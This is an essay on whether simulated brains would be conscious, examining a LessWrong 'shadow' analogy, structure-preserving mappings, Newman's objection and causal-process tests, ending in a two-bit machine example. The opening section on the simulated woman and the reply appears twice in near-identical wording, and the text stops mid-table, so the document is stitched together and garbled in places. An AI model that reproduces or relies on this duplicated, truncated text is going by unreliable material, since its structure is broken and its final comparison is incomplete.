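# Simulated minds, isomorphism and the shadow analogy: when a mapping makes a conscious copy

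## The simulated woman and the shadow: the argument and the reply

A whole-brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether one would be conscious. Much of the argument is about whether the correspondence between the simulation's states and the brain's states implies anything about experience.

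In this debate, "conscious" means only having experiences, such as the way red looks or the pain of a toothache. Intelligence is a separate matter, since we might doubt that a machine felt anything even if it could plan a journey or hold a conversation. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways people might upload themselves to a nonbiological system: gradually replacing the parts of the brain, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Anyone who plans to be scanned would presumably want to know beforehand whether the upload will have experiences.

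Simulation itself is a simple idea. A program takes a model in some initial configuration and, as *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* describes it, changes the model by applying rules over and over. The model's state is its complete condition at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. Its transition rule gives the next state from the present state and the input. *Why you should believe John* (2007), a blog post that takes the possibility of simulated people for granted, applies the scheme to a brain. At time t the brain is in state s(t) and receives input i(t), such as what the eyes see. The program works out

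s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t))

where f is the transition rule. It also produces outputs, such as movements, and then it repeats the step. For a toy brain of three neurons with no input, the state could be a list of which neurons are firing, and f could be the rule that a neuron fires next if both of the others are firing now. If the first two neurons are firing, then at the next step only the third fires, and after that none do. A real brain would need an enormously longer list and a far more complicated f, but the same kind of step. The 2007 post also points out that one computer could simulate two people by dividing its time, with each running at half speed. Nothing in f fixes how fast the steps must come in the outside world, or what the machine is made of.

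Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Some versions add that nothing can be conscious without such a computation. If Simone's brain is conscious because of the computation it carries out, then anything else that carries out that computation is conscious too. Many people who write about uploading start from this view, though some later move away from it. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* reports that its author's confidence in the view fell from about 80% to about 30%, though it warns that such numbers are slippery.

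### Simone on the computer, Simone on paper

In 2010 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as simplicio, used a thought experiment to try to show that the case for conscious uploads leads to absurdity. An arbitrarily powerful computer simulates the brain of Simone, a member of the public, along with the signals that enter and leave it. Any level of detail would do, but simplicio suggests simulating every atom to leave less room for doubt. The experimenters then send signals to the parts of the simulated brain that handle hearing and language, asking Simone whether she still has the feeling of consciousness she had in her biological body.

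The simulated Simone will almost certainly answer yes. Simone's brain obeys physical law, so a calculation that tracks the physics correctly will produce the same answer her brain would have. Expecting a different answer would mean believing that something beyond the physics controls what Simone says. That view is Cartesian dualism, the doctrine that the mind is a separate substance acting on the body, and simplicio rejects it. Until the night before writing, simplicio would have believed the simulated Simone. A simulation that behaved exactly like her but felt nothing seemed uncomfortably close to a philosophical zombie, an imagined being physically identical to a person but without experience.

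The computer only produces a huge sequence of zeros and ones, which a screen and a loudspeaker turn into pictures and sound. A patient person could do the same arithmetic by hand, given a stupendous amount of time, a lot of paper and perhaps a calculator. The person would work out, atom by atom, what happens when the question reaches Simone's ears, and would eventually arrive at her answer, which would again be yes. This time simplicio does not believe it, arguing that if marks in graphite, which mean nothing outside human minds, can produce an experience, then consciousness might as well be magic.

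Set out as premises, the argument is short:

1. The pencil-and-paper calculation is not conscious.
2. The computer does nothing relevant to consciousness that the pencil and paper do not also do.
3. So the simulation on the computer is not conscious either.

Since computational functionalism implies that both are conscious, it must be rejected as well. The second premise is well supported, at least for computational functionalists, because the two calculations go through the same steps. The first premise rests on Simplicio's inability to believe otherwise.

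Simplicio then explains why the computer had ever seemed convincing, and blames the imagination. People tend to picture a simulated brain as something like a scene from a virtual world, with little pulses running along little neurons, where causes and effects are easy to see. But inside the machine there are only scattered logical operations, with no physical relation to the atoms they represent. Simplicio concludes that the simulated consciousness matches the biological one "in a similar way to how my shadow is isomorphic to me". Someone who knew American Sign Language could make her shadow sign that it was conscious, but the signing would not mean much.

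Two further suggestions accompany the shadow analogy. One is that the computer's zeros and ones relate to Simone only because outsiders choose to interpret them that way. The other is a guess that consciousness needs a certain physical pattern of energy flow. On that guess, a brain rebuilt neuron by neuron in silicon might have the pattern, but a general-purpose computer would not. A commenter complained, fairly, that the piece made a strong claim in its headline and ended with a weak one.

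### What the reply claims

An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two systems that preserves the chosen structure in both directions. A shadow doesn't fit this strict definition well, and the reply that set off the dispute starts from that mismatch and contains two claims.

The first concerns information. The commenter wrote that the simulation is "all the information you contain (and then possibly some more)", whereas a shadow holds a very small subset of the information about a person, none of it particularly relevant to consciousness. The atom-by-atom model describes every atom in Simone's brain, while her shadow shows only her outline. If she stands still and stops worrying about the rent, a great deal changes in her brain but the outline stays the same.

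The second claim is that the simulation is running an algorithm at least as complex as the person's own, while the shadow is not running one. In the simulation, the present state and the transition rule produce the next state. The lamp and the woman determine what the shadow will be a second later, and the present shadow contributes nothing to it.

Both claims bear on the signing shadow, which I think is the most persuasive part of the analogy and also the most clearly mistaken.

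## The simulated woman and the shadow: the argument and the reply

A whole-brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether one would be conscious. Much of the argument is about whether the correspondence between the simulation's states and the brain's states implies anything about whether the simulation has experiences.

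In this debate, "conscious" means only having experiences, such as the way red looks or the pain of a toothache. Intelligence is a separate matter, since a machine might plan a journey or hold a conversation while we still doubted that it felt anything. Whether a machine could be conscious is a practical question for people who hope to upload themselves. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two routes to a nonbiological mind: replacing the parts of a brain gradually, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Anyone who plans to be scanned would presumably want to know beforehand whether the upload will have experiences.

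Simulation itself is a simple idea. A program takes a model in some initial configuration and, as *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* describes it, changes the model by applying rules over and over. The model's state is its complete condition at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. Its transition rule gives the next state from the present state and the input. *Why you should believe John* (2007), a blog post that takes the possibility of simulated people for granted, applies the scheme to a brain. At time t the brain is in state s(t) and receives input i(t), such as what the eyes see. The program works out

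s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t))

where f is the transition rule. It also produces outputs, such as movements, and then it repeats the step. For a toy brain of three neurons with no input, the state could be a list of which neurons are firing, and f could be the rule that a neuron fires next if both of the others are firing now. If only the first two neurons are firing, then at the next step only the third fires, and after that none do. A real brain would need an enormously longer list and a far more complicated f, but the same kind of step. The 2007 post also points out that one computer could simulate two people by dividing its time, with each running at half speed. Nothing in f fixes how fast the steps must come in the outside world, or what material the machine consists of.

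Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. (Some versions add that nothing can be conscious without such a computation.) If Simone's brain is conscious because of the computation it carries out, anything else that carries out that computation is conscious too. Many people who write about uploading start from this view, though not all of them keep it. In *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, the author reports that their confidence in the view fell from about 80% to about 30%, but warns that such numbers are slippery.

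### Simone on the computer, Simone on paper

In 2010 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as simplicio, tried to reduce the case for conscious uploads to absurdity. In the thought experiment, an arbitrarily powerful computer simulates the brain of a member of the public called Simone, along with the signals that enter and leave it. Any level of detail would do, but simplicio suggests simulating every atom to leave less room for doubt. The experimenters then feed signals into the parts of the simulated brain that handle hearing and language, and ask whether she still has the feeling of consciousness she had in her biological body.

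The simulated Simone will almost certainly answer yes. Simone's brain obeys physical law, so a calculation that tracks the physics correctly will produce the same answer her brain would have. Expecting a different answer would mean believing that something beyond physics had been affecting what Simone said. simplicio rejects this view, known as Cartesian dualism, which holds that the mind is a separate substance acting on the body. Until the night before writing, simplicio would have taken the simulated Simone at her word, because a simulation that behaved exactly like her but felt nothing seemed uncomfortably close to a philosophical zombie, an imagined being physically identical to a person but without experience.

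The argument then replaces the computer with a person working by hand. The computer only produces a huge sequence of zeros and ones, which a screen and a loudspeaker turn into pictures and sound. A person could do the same arithmetic with an enormous amount of time and paper, and perhaps a calculator. They would work out, atom by atom, what happens when the question reaches Simone's auditory system, and would eventually arrive at her answer, which would again be yes. This time simplicio does not believe it, because if graphite marks that mean nothing outside human minds can produce an experience, then consciousness might as well be magic.

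Set out as premises, the argument is short:

1. The pencil-and-paper calculation is not conscious.
2. The computer does nothing relevant to consciousness that the pencil and paper do not also do.
3. So the simulation on the computer is not conscious either.

Computational functionalism implies that both are conscious, so it must also be rejected. The second premise is well supported, at least for computational functionalists, because the two calculations go through the same steps. The first premise rests on Simplicio's inability to believe otherwise.

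According to simplicio, the computer seemed convincing because people imagine something like a scene from a virtual world, where little pulses run along little neurons and the causes and effects are easy to see. In simplicio's view, the machine contains only logical operations scattered throughout it, with no physical relation to the atoms they represent. The simulated consciousness, simplicio concluded, matches the biological one "in a similar way to how my shadow is isomorphic to me". Someone who knew American Sign Language could make her shadow sign that it was conscious, but the signing would not mean much.

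The shadow analogy comes with two other suggestions. The first is that the computer's zeros and ones relate to Simone only because outsiders choose to interpret them that way. The second is a guess that consciousness needs a certain physical pattern of energy flow, which a brain rebuilt neuron by neuron in silicon might have but a general-purpose computer would lack. A commenter fairly complained that the post opened with a strong claim and supported it with a weak one.

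### The reply

An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two systems that preserves the chosen structure in both directions. A shadow doesn't fit this strict definition well, as another commenter pointed out.

This commenter wrote that the simulation is "all the information you contain (and then possibly some more)", whereas a shadow holds a very small subset of the information about a person, none of it particularly relevant to consciousness. The atom-by-atom model describes every atom in Simone's brain, while a shadow shows only her outline. If she stops worrying about the rent while standing still, her outline stays the same even though a great deal changes in her brain.

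The commenter also claimed that the simulation's information goes through an algorithm at least as complex as the person's own, while the shadow "isn't being run at all". In the simulation, the present state and the transition rule produce the next state. A shadow on a wall has no effect on the shadow there a second later; the lamp and the woman's body produce both.

This removes most of the force of the signing shadow example. The shadow's message is true of the woman whose hands are in front of the lamp, because her brain chose the words and the shadow followed her fingers. The simulated Simone's "yes" comes from the simulated brain's own states, by steps that correspond to those in the biological brain. A contributor to the discussion of Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* uses this as a reason to believe her. Introspection, the argument goes, responds only to the causal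 structure of a brain at some level of detail, and the simulation preserves that structure by design. So both Simones form the same beliefs about their experience in the same way, and it would be a surprising coincidence if one were right and the other wrong. The argument is good if introspection does work like that. A critic who thinks experience is a physical property of living neurons, and that the program calculates the effects of this property without having it, will deny that introspection works that way.

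### Slower, or only stranger

The other commenters mostly disputed one premise or the other. Several agreed that either both the computer and the paper versions are conscious or neither is, and concluded that the paper Simone is conscious because it is the same thing running more slowly. One rewrote simplicio's line about graphite to express astonishment at blobs of protein throwing electrical impulses around. Another noticed that simplicio had been comparing a brain in motion with paper at rest. Energy flowing through a brain corresponds to somebody making and erasing marks, and graphite lying on a page corresponds to the electrical and chemical potentials in cells at an instant. Compared like for like, brains are as passive or as active as paper. That is correct, and it removes one source of the feeling that paper could not be conscious, though it gives no positive reason to think that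 it is.

Another complaint was that human intuition has had no practice with things on the scale of this simulation. The clerk doing the sums would live through billions of years for every simulated nanosecond. If an observer sped the scene up enough to converse with Simone, the clerk would vanish from sight and torrents of paper would split and join too fast to follow.

A smaller group denied that the two cases are alike. One of them argued that a high voltage on a wire reliably drives a set of logic gates through the next step, whereas a squiggle on a page doesn't force anyone to keep calculating, so the paper Simone may never form a single causal process. A tireless clerk would seem to answer this, but the objection also raises the question of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it actually carries out. Another commenter asked what distinguishes implementing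 an algorithm from replaying a video of it. Without an answer, it is unclear what "being run" means. One participant doubted that running matters at all, because they had come to think that consciousness belongs to any logically consistent description of a mind, whether or not anything in the world embodies it. On that view, the shadow's failure to run would be irrelevant.

The argument is related to John Searle's Chinese room, as the forum recognised. The pencil version still has its own supporters. In *The pen and paper argument against computational functionalism*, Vasco reproduces a recent statement of it from a website that collects arguments about digital consciousness. According to that statement, if computational functionalism is true, somebody could start writing a thousand years from now, spend a thousand years on the calculations, and thereby bring about the one second of experience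 that the reader is having now.

The statement describes two replies open to its opponents and a drawback of each. They can accept the result and say that strangeness is no guide to truth, as modern physics has often shown. But then they cannot object to rival theories for being strange, such as panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is spread throughout nature. Or they can add a condition, perhaps that the calculation must be sufficiently concentrated in space and time. Such a condition might be testable, but it is hard to justify and moves away from the usual reasons for holding computational functionalism.

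In reply to Vasco, a commenter named Toby supposed that the paper version of you was all that ever existed. Your thoughts and utterances would still be part of the world, yet you would never have existed as a conscious being, which Toby finds harder to accept than conscious paper. Vasco answered that describing a brain at the smallest scale physics recognises would take about 2.84 × 10^101 bits, while the universe has only about 10^80 atoms. That seems irrelevant to an argument about what is possible in principle, and Toby said so, noting that writing out a modern computer's work by hand is hopeless too. Vasco had a stronger objection about slowness. Toby had compared the paper mind to a traveller near the speed of light, whose brain runs slow as measured from Earth. Vasco replied that the traveller's brain, unlike the paper mind, still runs at normal speed in its own frame of reference.

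The deeper disagreement was over what the calculation on paper reproduces. Vasco holds that consciousness depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and that simple operations done by hand could copy a person's outputs but never the inner procedure. But an atom-by-atom calculation also tracks what happens between input and output, so the claim about the inner procedure needs more argument than the thread contains.

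Simplicio takes back much of the argument in two notes at the head of the original post. In one, simplicio grants that the argument looks like a rehash of the Chinese room, though a useful one, because it makes explicit some things that the older argument glosses over. In the other, more damaging note, simplicio admits to having seen what functionalism implies about the world, found it too weird to be true, and so made an argument from incredulity. That leaves the premise about paper without support, though it does not make the premise false. The shadow analogy can survive without that premise, because the analogy concerns what a match between two systems can establish.

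### Two theses in one shadow

The trouble with the analogy is that it runs together two theses about mappings:

- **A lossy mapping is not enough.** If a system matches a conscious brain only after most of the brain's structure has dropped out, the match gives no reason to call the system conscious.
- **Even a complete mapping is not enough.** A system could match the brain in every state and every step, and still not be conscious.

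Shadows are strong evidence for the claim about lossy mappings. But simplicio's conclusion about the computer depends on the claim about complete mappings, which shadows can't support because a shadow is far from a complete match. The reply is right about this, but escaping an objection to shadows does not show that the simulation is conscious, so one can accept the whole reply and still think that the simulated Simone feels nothing.

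Both theses need some qualification. If people stay conscious while their brains lose cells and molecules, some loss must be harmless, so the claim about lossy mappings needs an account of which losses matter. The word "complete" also needs a careful definition, because a printed log of every state that Simone's brain passed through would contain all the information without running anything. The two theses therefore have to be examined separately, since evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

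For complete mappings, much depends on whether what a brain does in having an experience is a computation. A participant in the discussion of *We are not living in a simulation* contrasts arithmetic with gravity. Multiplying 1234 by 5678 is a computation, and any device that carries it out has really multiplied. Jupiter's gravitational pull seems to be more than a computation. If experience is like that pull, repeating the brain's computation in another material does not repeat what the brain does. Specialists have not settled which it is. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey that classifies the reasons for doubting digital consciousness, states that its authors disagree about how strong those reasons are.

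## What a structure-preserving mapping can leave out

For any system with states and a transition rule, there is an exact way to say whether a mapping preserves the system's structure and how much it loses. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, gives the standard mathematical meaning of "structure": a set of elements together with relations or functions on them. In a system that changes over time, the elements are the states, and the function that matters most is the transition rule. Leaving inputs aside for the moment, write next(s) for the state that follows s. A mapping h assigns a state of a second system to every state of the first, and it preserves the transitions if, for every state s,

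h(next(s)) = next(h(s))

The "next" on the left is the first system's rule, and the one on the right is the second system's. You can let the first system take a step and then look up the matching state, or look up the matching state first and then let the second system take a step. The condition requires both routes to end in the same state, whatever state you start from. Mathematicians say the mapping commutes with the step.

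A mapping that satisfies the condition is a homomorphism, which may send many states of the first system to one state of the second. An isomorphism must also be one-to-one and pair every state of the second system with a state of the first, so anyone who knows the state of either system can work out the state of the other. If the systems take inputs, the mapping must also translate them, since Simone's ear receives sound and the simulated ear receives numbers. The condition must then hold for every input as well as every state.

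### A counter with four states

A counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0 has four states, so it takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, to say which one it is in. Recording only whether the state is odd or even throws away half of that information. So does recording only whether it is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3).

| The counter's step | Odd or even | Low or high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | even → odd | low → low |
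| 1 → 2 | odd → even | low → high |
| 2 → 3 | even → odd | high → high |
| 3 → 0 | odd → even | high → low |

The counter alternates between even and odd, so a two-state machine that flips at every step will always match its parity, and the mapping satisfies the condition. The mapping still loses information, because "odd" could mean either 1 or 3.

Grouping the counter's states into low and high doesn't work, because the current label doesn't determine the next one. Low leads to low if the counter is at 0 and to high if it is at 1, so no two-state machine with a fixed rule can follow the counter. *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes* exclude this case by defining a determinate machine as one that behaves like a closed, single-valued transformation, meaning that each state has exactly one successor, which is also one of the machine's states. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic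 Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, call this requirement dynamical closure, or lumpability, and impose it on any grouping of physical states that is supposed to belong to the system itself and not to an observer's description.

The current low/high label determines the next one if we also remember the previous label. For example, low after high is followed by low, while low after low is followed by high. But there are four such pairs of labels, one for each state of the counter, so remembering the previous label restores everything the mapping had dropped.

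The simplest mapping sends the counter's states 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the only state of a one-state machine. The condition holds, because stepping and then mapping leads to the same state as mapping and then stepping, but no information about the counter survives. The same machine is a homomorphic image of a brain, a hurricane and a game of chess. Preserving structure is easy when a mapping can lose information, so the bare fact that a system is a homomorphic image of a brain is no evidence that it has anything interesting in common with one.

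There are fifteen ways to sort the counter's four states into groups, and only three satisfy the condition: keeping every state separate, sorting by odd and even, and grouping all four together. So the condition restricts which distinctions a mapping can drop, but doesn't require it to keep any.

Preserving structure also doesn't guarantee relevance. Suppose Simone wears a digital watch, and we map the complete state of Simone-plus-watch to the state of the watch alone. The watch's next state depends only on its present state, so the mapping commutes with the step. It preserves part of the larger system's dynamics but nothing about Simone. The forum reply to simplicio therefore had to make a point about relevance as well as quantity.

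### Counting what a silhouette loses

A very crude model shows how much a shadow leaves out. A cube is divided into 3 × 3 × 3 cells, each either full or empty, and every arrangement counts as a solid, including those with cells floating in mid-air. With 27 cells, there are 2^27 = 134,217,728 solids. Parallel light shining straight at one face casts a 3 × 3 pattern of squares on the wall behind, where a square is dark if at least one of the three cells in line with it is full. There are only 2^9 = 512 possible silhouettes, so on average each one fits 262,144 different solids.

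Individual shadows vary widely around this average. If the wall is blank, nothing stands in front of the lamp. For each dark square, the three cells in line with it could be full or empty in any of seven ways (the eight possible combinations minus the one in which all three are empty). A silhouette with k dark squares therefore fits 7^k solids, and the completely dark one fits 7^9 = 40,353,607, about 30% of all possible solids. A solid block, a hollow block and a sheet one cell thick all cast this shadow.

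Describing the solid takes 27 bits. The silhouette can carry at most 9 bits, and for a solid chosen at random it supplies about 4.9 on average, because dark squares are much more common than light ones.

Shadows from several sides would help, but they can still fail to distinguish different structures. If the cube is lit along each of its three axes in turn, the full block and the hollow one cast identical sets of shadows. Even nine filled cells can make all three shadows completely dark, if they are placed so that every line of three positions along any axis contains exactly one filled cell.

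The silhouette also fails the commuting condition, for the same reason as the low/high labels: the present silhouette and the instruction "turn" do not determine the next silhouette. A single full cell at the centre of the cube casts one dark square, and so does a row of three full cells that runs through the centre and points at the lamp. After a quarter-turn about the vertical axis, the single cell still casts one square, but the row casts a bar three squares wide. Similarly, if a woman points straight at the lamp, her arm does not show in her shadow until she turns.

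A shadow is not strictly isomorphic to its owner, and for an ordinary movement like turning round, it isn't even a homomorphic image. Simplicio may have used "isomorphic" loosely, to mean only that the shadow resembles the woman and moves when she does. But we can learn little from that loose resemblance about the simulation, which was supposed to match Simone atom by atom and step by step.

### Which way the mapping runs

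Requiring a computer to be isomorphic to a brain in every physical detail would be too strict, because both have details that are irrelevant to the computation, such as the computer's fan, clock and small voltage differences. Kanai and Ma therefore define implementation through a mapping from the set of physical states, X, onto the set of computational states, S. Many physical states may share one computational state, but every state in S must correspond to at least one physical state, and the physical and computational steps must match for every input on which the computation is defined.

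Take a machine made of the four-state counter and a lamp that goes on and off at alternate steps. Describing the counter and the lamp separately gives eight combinations. If we ignore the lamp, these eight map onto the counter's four states, so the machine implements the counter with states to spare. The two-state flipping machine cannot implement the counter, because assigning one computational state to each of its two physical states covers at most two of the counter's four. So although a homomorphism connects the counter and the flipper, the counter implements the flipper but not vice versa.

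If the mapping went from the computation to the physical system, the one-state machine would implement every computation, because any computation can be mapped onto a single state without breaking the condition. The correct direction, from the physical system to the computation, avoids this absurdity because a one-state system can implement only a one-state computation.

The same count rules out the silhouette. Its 512 states can map to at most 512 of the solid's 134,217,728 states, or one in 262,144. A program that updates all 27 cells has enough states, and storing extra information, such as the date and the colour of the wallpaper, does no harm. The forum commenter was therefore right to allow the simulation some extra information.

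Kanai and Ma group the physical states of each system and then map the groups one-to-one, so a brain and a computer can count as isomorphic even if their individual physical states don't match one-to-one. They work this out only for systems with finitely many states, separate time steps and no randomness. They leave noisy and continuous systems, which presumably include brains, for future work.

Having enough states is only a minimum requirement. The wall behind the shadow and an ordinary rock both contain far more atoms than the grid has cells, and there is a well-known dispute over whether a computation could be found in them using some contrived coding. The count applies to the shadow's outline because simplicio compared the outline with Simone.

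### Newman's objection

Even if a mapping passes all of these tests and is a true isomorphism, it may tell us very little, according to an argument by the mathematician Newman (1928) in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it.

Newman used the same idea of structure as above. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one-to-one so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other's. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The people and the dots have nothing else in common. In a footnote he describes four people who each know exactly two of the others, so the lines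 form a ring. The counter has the same structure if we ignore the direction of its steps.

If we can choose the relation after the fact, we can give any structure to any collection of the right size. For example, we can pair a spoon, a cup, a candle and a key with a counter's numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and say that one object "leads to" another whenever the counter steps from the first object's number to the second's. The objects then have the structure of the counter. This works because a relation, in Russell's sense, is just a list of which things go with which. So if all we know about the world is that some relation gives it a certain structure, we know only how many things it contains.

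An obvious reply is that the spoon doesn't really lead to the cup. Newman considered restricting the claim to real relations and excluding "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between, but he thought this would not help. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and the structure we want connects a to each of the other three and makes no other connections. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" does exactly that. It is trivial, but it isn't fictitious in this sense. Russell's defender would then have to insist on an "important" relation. But if we know only which pairs the candidates connect, we can't judge their importance, and Newman thought it absurd to make importance one of the basic qualities of the world.

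Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events being next to each other in space and time. This weakens Russell's position, because if we can know one non-structural thing, it is hard to say why we could not know others. Russell's view of the challenge is less certain than it looks, because Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed text of Russell's letter to Newman.

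Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, applies Newman's objection to theories that describe experience by a mathematical structure, such as a space in which the distance between two colours stands for how different they look. If such a theory specifies only that some relation among experiences has the given form, we can learn nothing from it beyond how many experiences there are. With people, we can solve this by explaining that the relation we mean is similarity, but we can't explain that to a bat, or to a machine that doesn't use words as we do.

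One of Kleiner's main examples is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the causal structure a physical system has for itself, not with its computation. The theory assigns a complicated mathematical structure to a system in a given state, but Kleiner objects that it provides no way to translate that structure into felt experience. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) claim in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that the theory does offer an answer to Newman's objection. They accept that describing red only by its relations to other colours could be trivial, but they think red also has an internal structure, on which those relations depend.

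Giving red an internal structure doesn't help much by itself, because the internal relations need identifying just as the external ones did. The answer is more convincing for visual space, where introspection can pick out some of the relations, such as one region including another. Introspection can't do this for colour, and Hendren and colleagues admit that the internal structure they propose for colour is a placeholder.

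Kleiner proposes a different remedy based on symmetries. A symmetry, or automorphism, is a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves its relations. The counter has four, because shifting every state by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places leaves the order of the steps unchanged. Two identical counters are therefore isomorphic in four different ways, and nothing in their structure determines which one is correct. On Kleiner's proposal, a suitable list of pairs is not enough for a relation in the mathematics to describe experience. There must also be a corresponding felt relation, such as the similarity of two shades of red, that is preserved by exactly the changes of experience that preserve the mathematical relation.

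Kleiner acknowledges that this test doesn't work for structures without symmetries. If the counter has a bell that rings at 0, shifting the states no longer preserves everything, so the only symmetry is the one that changes nothing. That is still the only symmetry after a second bell is added at 1, so the test can't distinguish one bell from two. Something as irregular as a brain's wiring would presumably raise the same difficulty.

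The argument about simulated brains starts from a better position than Russell's because he was discussing events that nobody perceives, whereas an engineer can change a voltage and see the effect. A computational functionalist can therefore require the mapping to preserve the relation of one state physically producing the next, which rules out the spoon and the cup.

But even this relation may not be enough, as a participant in the forum thread *Defining causal isomorphism* noticed. Suppose a reversible computation, in which every state has only one possible predecessor, simulates a brain and never returns to an earlier state. A second program stores a copy of the simulation's starting state, s₀, and counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can pair the state that the simulation reaches after n steps with (s₀, n), the stored copy and the counter's value. This pairing is one-to-one, and it commutes because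 the counter goes up by one whenever the simulation takes a step. Strictly speaking, the two runs are isomorphic.

The participant's intuition was that the simulation could be conscious but a frozen copy with a counter beside it could not. Another participant replied that a structure-preserving mapping doesn't help until someone says what the structure of consciousness is, and asked whether a program that prints the first ten numbers has the same structure as one that speaks them. The reply is fair, but the structure should also include how a system responds to different inputs, as a brain does. In a single run that never repeats a state, the relation "produces the next state" puts the states in a line, so by that relation alone, any two such runs of the same length have the same structure. Suppose the four-state counter has one button that moves it forward and another that moves it back.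 From 0 it can go to either 1 or 3. A program that only counts upwards goes to the same next state whichever button you press, so no mapping can make it match the counter.

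## Why shadows, recordings and lookup tables do not run what they match

A system can respond correctly to every input without doing any computing of its own. The forum commenter meant this when denying that the shadow was being run. To make that claim precise, we need a test that distinguishes a running simulation from a shadow. Philosophers of science had already worked on part of this problem for reasons unrelated to minds.

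### Causal processes and moving shadows

A billiard ball rolling across a table is a causal process, because what the ball does now helps determine what it does next. A shadow sliding across the same table looks like a single moving thing, but it is a pseudo-process, because the lamp and the object blocking its light produce each position separately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* explains why physics needs this distinction. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, nothing can travel faster than light, yet a spot of light can sweep across a wall faster than that. If a lamp turns once a second at the centre of a circular wall with a radius of 50,000 kilometres, its spot moves round the wall at about 314,000 kilometres a second, slightly faster than light. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that this breaks no law, because the limit applies only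 to causal processes. Each patch of wall gets its own light from the lamp, so nothing travels from one patch to the next.

In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed testing whether a process is causal by making a local change, or mark, at one point and then leaving the process alone. If the mark is still there further along, and everywhere in between, the process has transmitted it, and a process that can do this is causal. A scratched car still has its scratch at the end of the street. But if you hold a red filter against a wall as a white spot of light passes, the spot turns red there and is white again as soon as it has moved on. Salmon wanted a test that involved interfering with the process because predictability doesn't distinguish causal processes from shadows. In 1948 Bertrand Russell had described a "causal line" as a series of events in which some let us infer others, whatever is happening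 elsewhere. Salmon objected that we can also infer where a steadily moving shadow will be in a second.

The requirement to leave the process alone is needed because otherwise someone could keep the spot red all the way by running beside the wall with the filter. But sound waves exist only through continual interactions with the air, so a strict version of the requirement would stop them from counting as causal. A shadow can also be marked indirectly. If a passenger holds a flag out of a car window, the car's shadow has a flag on it from then on, even though the shadow does not carry the mark.

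Pruss (2007), in *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots*, gives a neater counterexample. An experimenter marks a slowly moving spot of light on a wall by putting a light-following beetle in it. The beetle walks along with the spot, so the mark is still there at the far end. The experimenter could send a colleague a message this way, with one beetle meaning dinner out and two meaning no dinner. Salmon might object that the beetle has to keep interacting with the light, but paint on a deer's back also has to keep sticking to the deer, and we still say the deer carries the paint. In another version, the wall consists of small electric lights with separate timers and power cells, which happen to come on in the right order. The beetle follows the spot just as well, although there is no beam.

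The beetle is a good objection to Salmon's attempt to define causal processes by marks. It gives less support to the claim that a shadow runs the computation it matches, because the spot would follow the same path even if the beetle fell off. In a computation, changing the present state has to change the later states.

Salmon gave up the mark test in *Causality and explanation* (1997) and accepted a theory based on conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, which a causal process transmits and a shadow does not. This may be a better account of causal processes in general, but it can't be used to determine what a system is running, because a film projector and a computer both transmit energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related complaint, that the theory doesn't identify which features of a process matter to its outcome. For example, chalk on a cue ball travels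 with the ball to the collision but doesn't explain why the black ball drops into the pocket.

It helps to keep Salmon's idea of interfering but ask more specifically what changes after an intervention, which sets one part of a system to a chosen value from outside.

### A machine with two bits

Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a machine small enough to work through by hand. It holds two values, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and its output is x. The rule for the next step is

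x′ = y
y′ = x XOR u

where XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. In words, the new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x, flipped if the input is 1. Suppose the machine starts at (0, 0) and receives the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0. The last column of this table shows what happens if somebody reaches in at step 2 and sets x to 0.

| Step | Input | State (x, y) | State after setting x to 0 at step 2 |
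|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | – | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Without the intervention, the machine outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The intervention changes the output at step 4 from 1 to 0. Step 3 is unaffected because the value of x passes into y and then back into x. The difference would reappear at every second step for as long as the machine ran, whatever the later inputs, because each output is the output from two steps earlier, flipped if the input at that time was 1.

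Kanai and Ma compare this machine with four physical systems: a pair of real registers, a recording, a lookup table and an unfolded circuit. This report adds a fifth, a display wired to x, to represent the shadow. The display, the recording and the table have no obvious internal counterpart to x, so for these three the intervention sets the output to 0 at step 2.

| Candidate | Outputs if the first input is 0 | Output at step 4 after the intervention | What it matches |
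|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | – |
| Two registers | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | All inputs and outputs, and internal interventions |
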